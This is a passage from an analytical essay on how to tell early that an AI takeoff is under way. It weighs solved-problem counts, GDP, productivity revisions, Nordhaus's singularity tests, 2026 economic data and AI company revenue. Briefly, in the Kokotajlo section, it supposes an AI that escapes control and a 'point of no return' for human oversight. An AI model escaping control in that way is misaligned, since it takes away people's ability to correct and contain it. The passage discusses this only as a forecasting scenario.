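| 100 most-discussed problems | about 0.9 | over 4 years | 4 months |
| Seven Millennium Prize problems | 0.04 | a century | 8 years |

The table understates the waits for vulnerabilities, which people often disclose in batches. It shows why a list of important problems is nearly useless for detecting a doubling but can reveal a tenfold rise within months. A few months without a solution mean very little. In August, METR reasonably called the Millennium Prize problems too sparse to use, because mathematicians had solved only one since 2000. The Riemann hypothesis, another of them, was solved three months later.

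Frequent events give earlier notice of a speed-up, but they leave more doubt about its cause. Someone watching OpenSSL could have noticed a speed-up in the first half of 2026 without knowing whether AI had become better at finding flaws or people had simply started looking. There is less doubt with famous mathematical problems, because mathematicians had already spent decades trying to solve them. An observer who waited for those solutions would have had much stronger evidence, but only after the speed-up was well under way.

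A list of famous problems also runs out quickly once solving speeds up. At the pace of the six months to December, the remaining 68 problems would all be solved in about 13 months. After that, the count of new solutions would fall to zero, however capable AI had become.

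## Output, productivity and revenue as signs of takeoff

National output includes nearly everyone's work, unlike a count of solved problems, which covers only the work of a few specialists. Christiano's test for a fast takeoff uses output alone. Statistical offices now publish quarterly figures within a month or two, giving economists far more data than anyone had in 1815. These figures could reveal a fast takeoff in time only if AI affects output soon enough and economists recognise the effect soon enough.

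### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, is a poor guide to the date and speed of an AI takeoff. He thinks forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but not necessarily after the same delay.

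Kokotajlo listed several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, testing them and building factories, which may take longer than winning a political struggle. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction but would be too expensive to replace many workers. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves. Research might move so fast that much better machines arrived while companies were still installing the earlier ones, and growth would then go from 3% a year to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between.

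In that last case, Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast even if people had watched AI improve for years. The test could also wrongly classify a fast takeoff as gradual. Suppose a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI might soon escape control, but its cost could keep it from changing the economy for years. Growth in world output would then rise slowly enough for the takeoff to count as gradual.

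Kokotajlo also offered a historical parallel, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until about 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for output in that period, grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth doubled, from 0.09% to 0.18%. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported his view less than he had thought, though he still considered a large gap between loss of control and growth plausible. Both used figures that historians estimated long afterwards, so their exchange doesn't address what anyone in 1700 could have known about growth.

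The argument is strongest as a warning that a dangerous takeoff may be under way even if GDP stays on trend. Growth of 10% a year would be much more informative, because Kokotajlo himself could think of nothing except AI that was likely to cause it within about twenty years. He also agreed with another reader that AI companies' share prices are a significantly better measure than world GDP, since investors try to look ahead.

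### Why output can lag behind AI or run ahead of it

Slow adoption is the simplest cause of delay. Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about a century after Watt's patent. If AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive, and companies extend it to another 4% of all work each year, it adds only one percentage point to annual productivity growth.

Companies also have to reorganise around a new technology by retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning jobs. This is a form of investment, but the national accounts mostly leave it out. They count the hours that staff spend on it without counting what those hours produce, so measured productivity falls below its true path. Later, when the effort tapers off and the benefits continue, measured productivity grows too fast. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the "productivity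 J-curve". In this example, true productivity grows 2% every year:

| Year | Uncounted investment, as a share of output | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0% | 2% | 3.0% |

The measured figures would show a slowdown and then a trend break, although neither took place. But the J-curve cannot obscure a very large change for long, because uncounted investment would have to reach 7% of output in the first year and 20% by the third to make true growth of 10% look like 2%.

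Output statistics can also understate gains in services that are free or rapidly getting cheaper. Suppose clients pay lawyers $500 each to check 1,000 contracts a year, and an AI service then cuts the price to $5. Clients now have 20,000 contracts checked, but total spending falls from $500,000 to $100,000. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a lower price, its real output has risen twentyfold. If they treat it as an unrelated new product, they record the loss of most of an industry. Even if they treat it as the same service, its share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths, so further gains will barely affect total output. Cotton cloth's share fell in the same way as its price dropped.

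Investment booms raise output before AI has made anyone more productive. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not it later proves useful. Fast growth during a boom may therefore reflect what investors expect of AI more than what AI has done.

### The American speed-up of the 1990s

US productivity growth had a well-documented trend break in the mid-1990s, also during a boom in computer investment. Output per hour outside farming grew close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% a year from then until 1995, and about 3% a year again from 1996. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the estimates of long-run growth that official bodies and private forecasters published each January or February.

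| Estimate made in | Congressional Budget Office | White House Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Most of the increase came in 2000, about four years after the break. The estimates peaked about a year later, just as a recession began.

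The early data gave forecasters little reason to change their minds. In January 1997, the official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%, which suggested a slowdown. That estimate was revised to 1.3% a year later and 2.5% by January 1999. Late in 1999, officials changed how they measured output, and forecasters raised their estimates within months. The new method added 0.4 points a year to output growth in 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98, so it raised estimates of the current trend while making the speed-up look slightly smaller.

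Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule matches the forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

After a lasting change in growth, this cautious rule takes almost six years to move halfway to the new rate. Better early data would not have helped it much, although Edge and colleagues stress the role of poor data. When they applied the rule to the figures as revised by 2004, its estimate rose only 0.1 points between 1995 and 1999. Forecasters mostly needed more years of growth at the new rate, which agrees with the general finding of Goto and colleagues that later data matter more than revisions.

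The delay was long partly because the change was small. Both the speed-up of the 1990s and the slowdown of the 1970s were about as large as the typical year-to-year variation. If productivity growth jumped from 2% to 20%, an estimate made with the same rule would rise by 2.1 points in the first year, more than any of these forecasters raised theirs in the whole of the 1990s. National statistics would therefore show a takeoff quickly once it had spread through the economy, but the early stages, when AI adds a point or two to growth, are much harder to detect.

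Using more than one data series can reveal a change in trend growth sooner. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich added workers' real pay and consumer spending, both measured per hour worked, to productivity data because, in economic theory, both follow productivity over the long run. Their model assumes that the economy is in one of two states, with trend growth of either 2.9% or 1.3%, and estimates the probability of each. Estimated from only the data available each August, the probability of the faster state had clearly risen by 1998 and was nearly 100% by 1999. In an earlier version, Kahn and Rich (2003) found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify such a change.

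This is a good result, but Kahn and Rich designed the model after the event. Its task was also easy, because the fast-growth state of the late 1990s closely resembled the one before 1973, whereas a takeoff would bring growth rates with no precedent. The model did less well later. In 2005 it began to signal a return to slow growth because pay had weakened. Officials then revised the pay figures upwards, and by November 2006 the model again strongly indicated fast growth.

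Economists also disagreed about why growth had sped up, which affected how long they expected it to last. According to Kahn and Rich, Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle and thought much of the rest was confined to the computer industry. In *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), Jorgenson and Stiroh credited rapid investment, a surge in hours worked and faster growth in total factor productivity (TFP). *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, later pointed out that the boom could not last because hours had been growing faster than the labour force, but that long-run prospects had improved considerably. Anderson and Kliesen, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe an eventual consensus that trend growth had risen because computer chip prices were falling faster. The boom had therefore combined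 a temporary rise in output with a lasting rise in trend growth, and nobody could separate the two with confidence until the boom was over.

Even the estimated size of the change was later revised. Goto and colleagues show that the Congressional Budget Office originally put underlying TFP growth for 1999 at 1.3%, then doubled that estimate in 2021.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

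Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI reinforce one another and economic growth rises rapidly. He proposed looking at the changes that should accompany growth as well as at growth itself, and concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, interprets this as not before 2100.

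In *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates his tests every month. By July it had set aside three of the six tests.

| Quantity | What it should do before a singularity | The lab's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily capital can replace labour | Easily enough for capital's share of income to rise as capital grows | Left out: hard to estimate regularly |
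| Productivity growth | Rise | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Strong evidence |
| Capital compared with output | Rise, perhaps faster and faster | Left out: could move either way |
| Share of capital that consists of computers, software and similar assets | Rise | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| Productivity gains missing from the national accounts | Rise | Left out for now: no regular data |

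The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because either a rise or a fall could be a sign of takeoff. The ratio might rise at first, as companies build data centres, and fall later, once machines produce more from each unit of capital.

With its own additions, the lab tracks twelve indicators. Six are neutral, four show mild evidence and two show strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". Its method makes the strong results less impressive than they sound. It estimates each series' normal variation from data up to 2019, then checks whether recent values are high relative to the series' 2010 level. An indicator in the top 5% of the expected range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% counts as mild.

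Because each series is compared with a fixed level, one that has kept rising at its old rate can end up in the top category. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing long upward trends, and neither shows a break in trend. The lab chose this approach deliberately, since a persistent trend towards capital might itself end in a transformation. Even if all twelve series were only varying around their 2010 levels, about two would show mild or strong evidence by chance.

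One of the lab's additions, the "network-adjusted" capital share, measures the most important limit in growth models where labour holds back output. It is the share of spending on a product that ultimately pays for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without human work. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. These figures are better evidence against an imminent takeoff of the whole economy than ordinary GDP growth is, because the capital share should change before economy-wide totals do. The measure would not reveal an AI that was already dangerous but still depended on human electricians.

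Rising real interest rates might also be an early sign of takeoff. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before the growth arrives. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates the current level as mild evidence. But rates also rise for ordinary reasons, such as heavy borrowing to build data centres. When the lab launched its indicators in June, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "lagging indicators", but most of the twelve indicators measure effects that would come fairly late.

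### Growth, productivity and pay in autumn 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the first official estimate, put American economic growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 3.4%. Less than a month later, the figure had been revised to 4.3%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The revision of 0.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the total rise in forecasters' estimates of the productivity trend in the 1990s. It is also hard to judge a trend from a single quarter, since growth had been 4% in the spring of 2025 and only 0.2% at the end of that year.

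Much of the growth came from building AI rather than using it. In the first estimate, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment rose 37.4% and spending on software 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Chip imports offset part of this, because GDP counts only domestic production. Housebuilding fell 3.3% as data centres crowded it out. Consumer spending also grew at 3.8%, so the AI boom was not the only cause of the growth.

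| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, third quarter, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Output per hour, third quarter, annual rate | 3.6% | 2.1% in the second quarter |
| Output per hour, over the past year | 2.1% | 2.3% a year on average from 1947 to 2006 |
| Labour's share of business income outside farming, second quarter | 52.8% | 66.2% at the end of 1960 |
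| Pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, third quarter | 49.6% | Lowest in nearly a century |

Output per hour is the better test of whether AI is making people more productive, and its growth has not sped up. It rose 2.1% over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, slightly less than the post-war average of 2.3% that Kahn and Rich give. The 2.1% figure predates the revision of GDP growth to 4.3%. If hours worked stay as reported, the revision should add 0.2 or 0.3 points, which would still leave productivity growth close to the post-war average.

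Quarterly productivity growth is volatile, so the 3.6% rate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is less dramatic than it looks. Quarterly rates have typically varied by nearly 4 points around their average, and more than two in five have been above 5% or below zero. They are also revised after publication. The second-quarter figure was 1.4% in August but 2.1% by November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026).

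Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low on two different measures. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). For businesses outside farming, workers' share was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordhaus's test predicts a falling share, but the decline began long before current AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve says the share stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before it began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

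Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives 53.7% for the first quarter, a fairly large drop of 0.9 points in three months. Revisions may explain some of the drop, because the previous quarter's figure comes from a different release. If the share kept falling that quickly for several years, it would be a clear break in the trend. The present level matters less for growth, since a fall from 60% to 53% raises long-run growth by only about 0.2 points a year in the growth model where labour is the scarce input.

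A gradual transition would produce all of these figures. Companies would invest heavily before they saw the benefits, capital's share would keep rising, and productivity would respond late. Even growth of 4.3%, if it lasted, would fall within the 4–5% a year that Moll and Imas expect in their argument against explosive growth. The early stages of a fast takeoff could produce the same figures, so they do little yet to distinguish the two.

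### Revenue as an earlier signal

AI developers' revenue should rise sooner than GDP, because customers start paying as soon as they find a model useful. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because he considers it the hardest to game. His figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, show the leading companies' revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

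This looks like rapid acceleration, but much of it could come from a change in weights. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, and each company keeps growing at a constant rate, 3.5-fold for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic:

| Year | Anthropic's share at the start of the year | Growth of combined revenue |
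|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 24% | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 48% | 6.6-fold |
| 4 | 72% | 8.2-fold |

Total growth nearly doubles although neither company has sped up, just as a steadily growing cotton industry could speed up British economic growth. If customers were also moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, part of Anthropic's growth would be revenue that OpenAI lost rather than new demand. Todd therefore suggested watching whether Anthropic kept growing as fast after it had caught up with OpenAI, or slowed to the industry's pace.

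Weights do not explain everything, because Anthropic's own growth sped up. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold. Annual rates based on one quarter are very noisy. If some large contracts start early and raise the quarter's revenue by 10%, the annual rate rises by 46%. Todd doubted that Anthropic could sustain the pace, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

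That shortage affects another price worth following, the cost of renting AI chips. It had usually fallen about 30% a year, but by spring 2026 it had risen 30% in four months. Todd reasons that if AI could do the work of an office employee, companies would bid up the price of computing power towards office wages. He estimates those wages at about $50 an hour in America, while one of Nvidia's H100 chips rents for about $2 an hour. A 30% rise is tiny compared with that gap, and a temporary shortage of chips could easily have caused it.

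The amount of warning AI revenue provides depends on how fast it grows. Suppose it starts at 0.2% of national output, quadruples every year and replaces no other spending. It would add 0.6 points to growth in the first year, 2.4 in the second and 9.6 in the third. The first year's effect is smaller than the November revision to GDP, and the second year's would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom. Someone tracking revenue would see the fourfold growth from the start, about two years before its effect became obvious in GDP, but would still have to judge whether it could continue.
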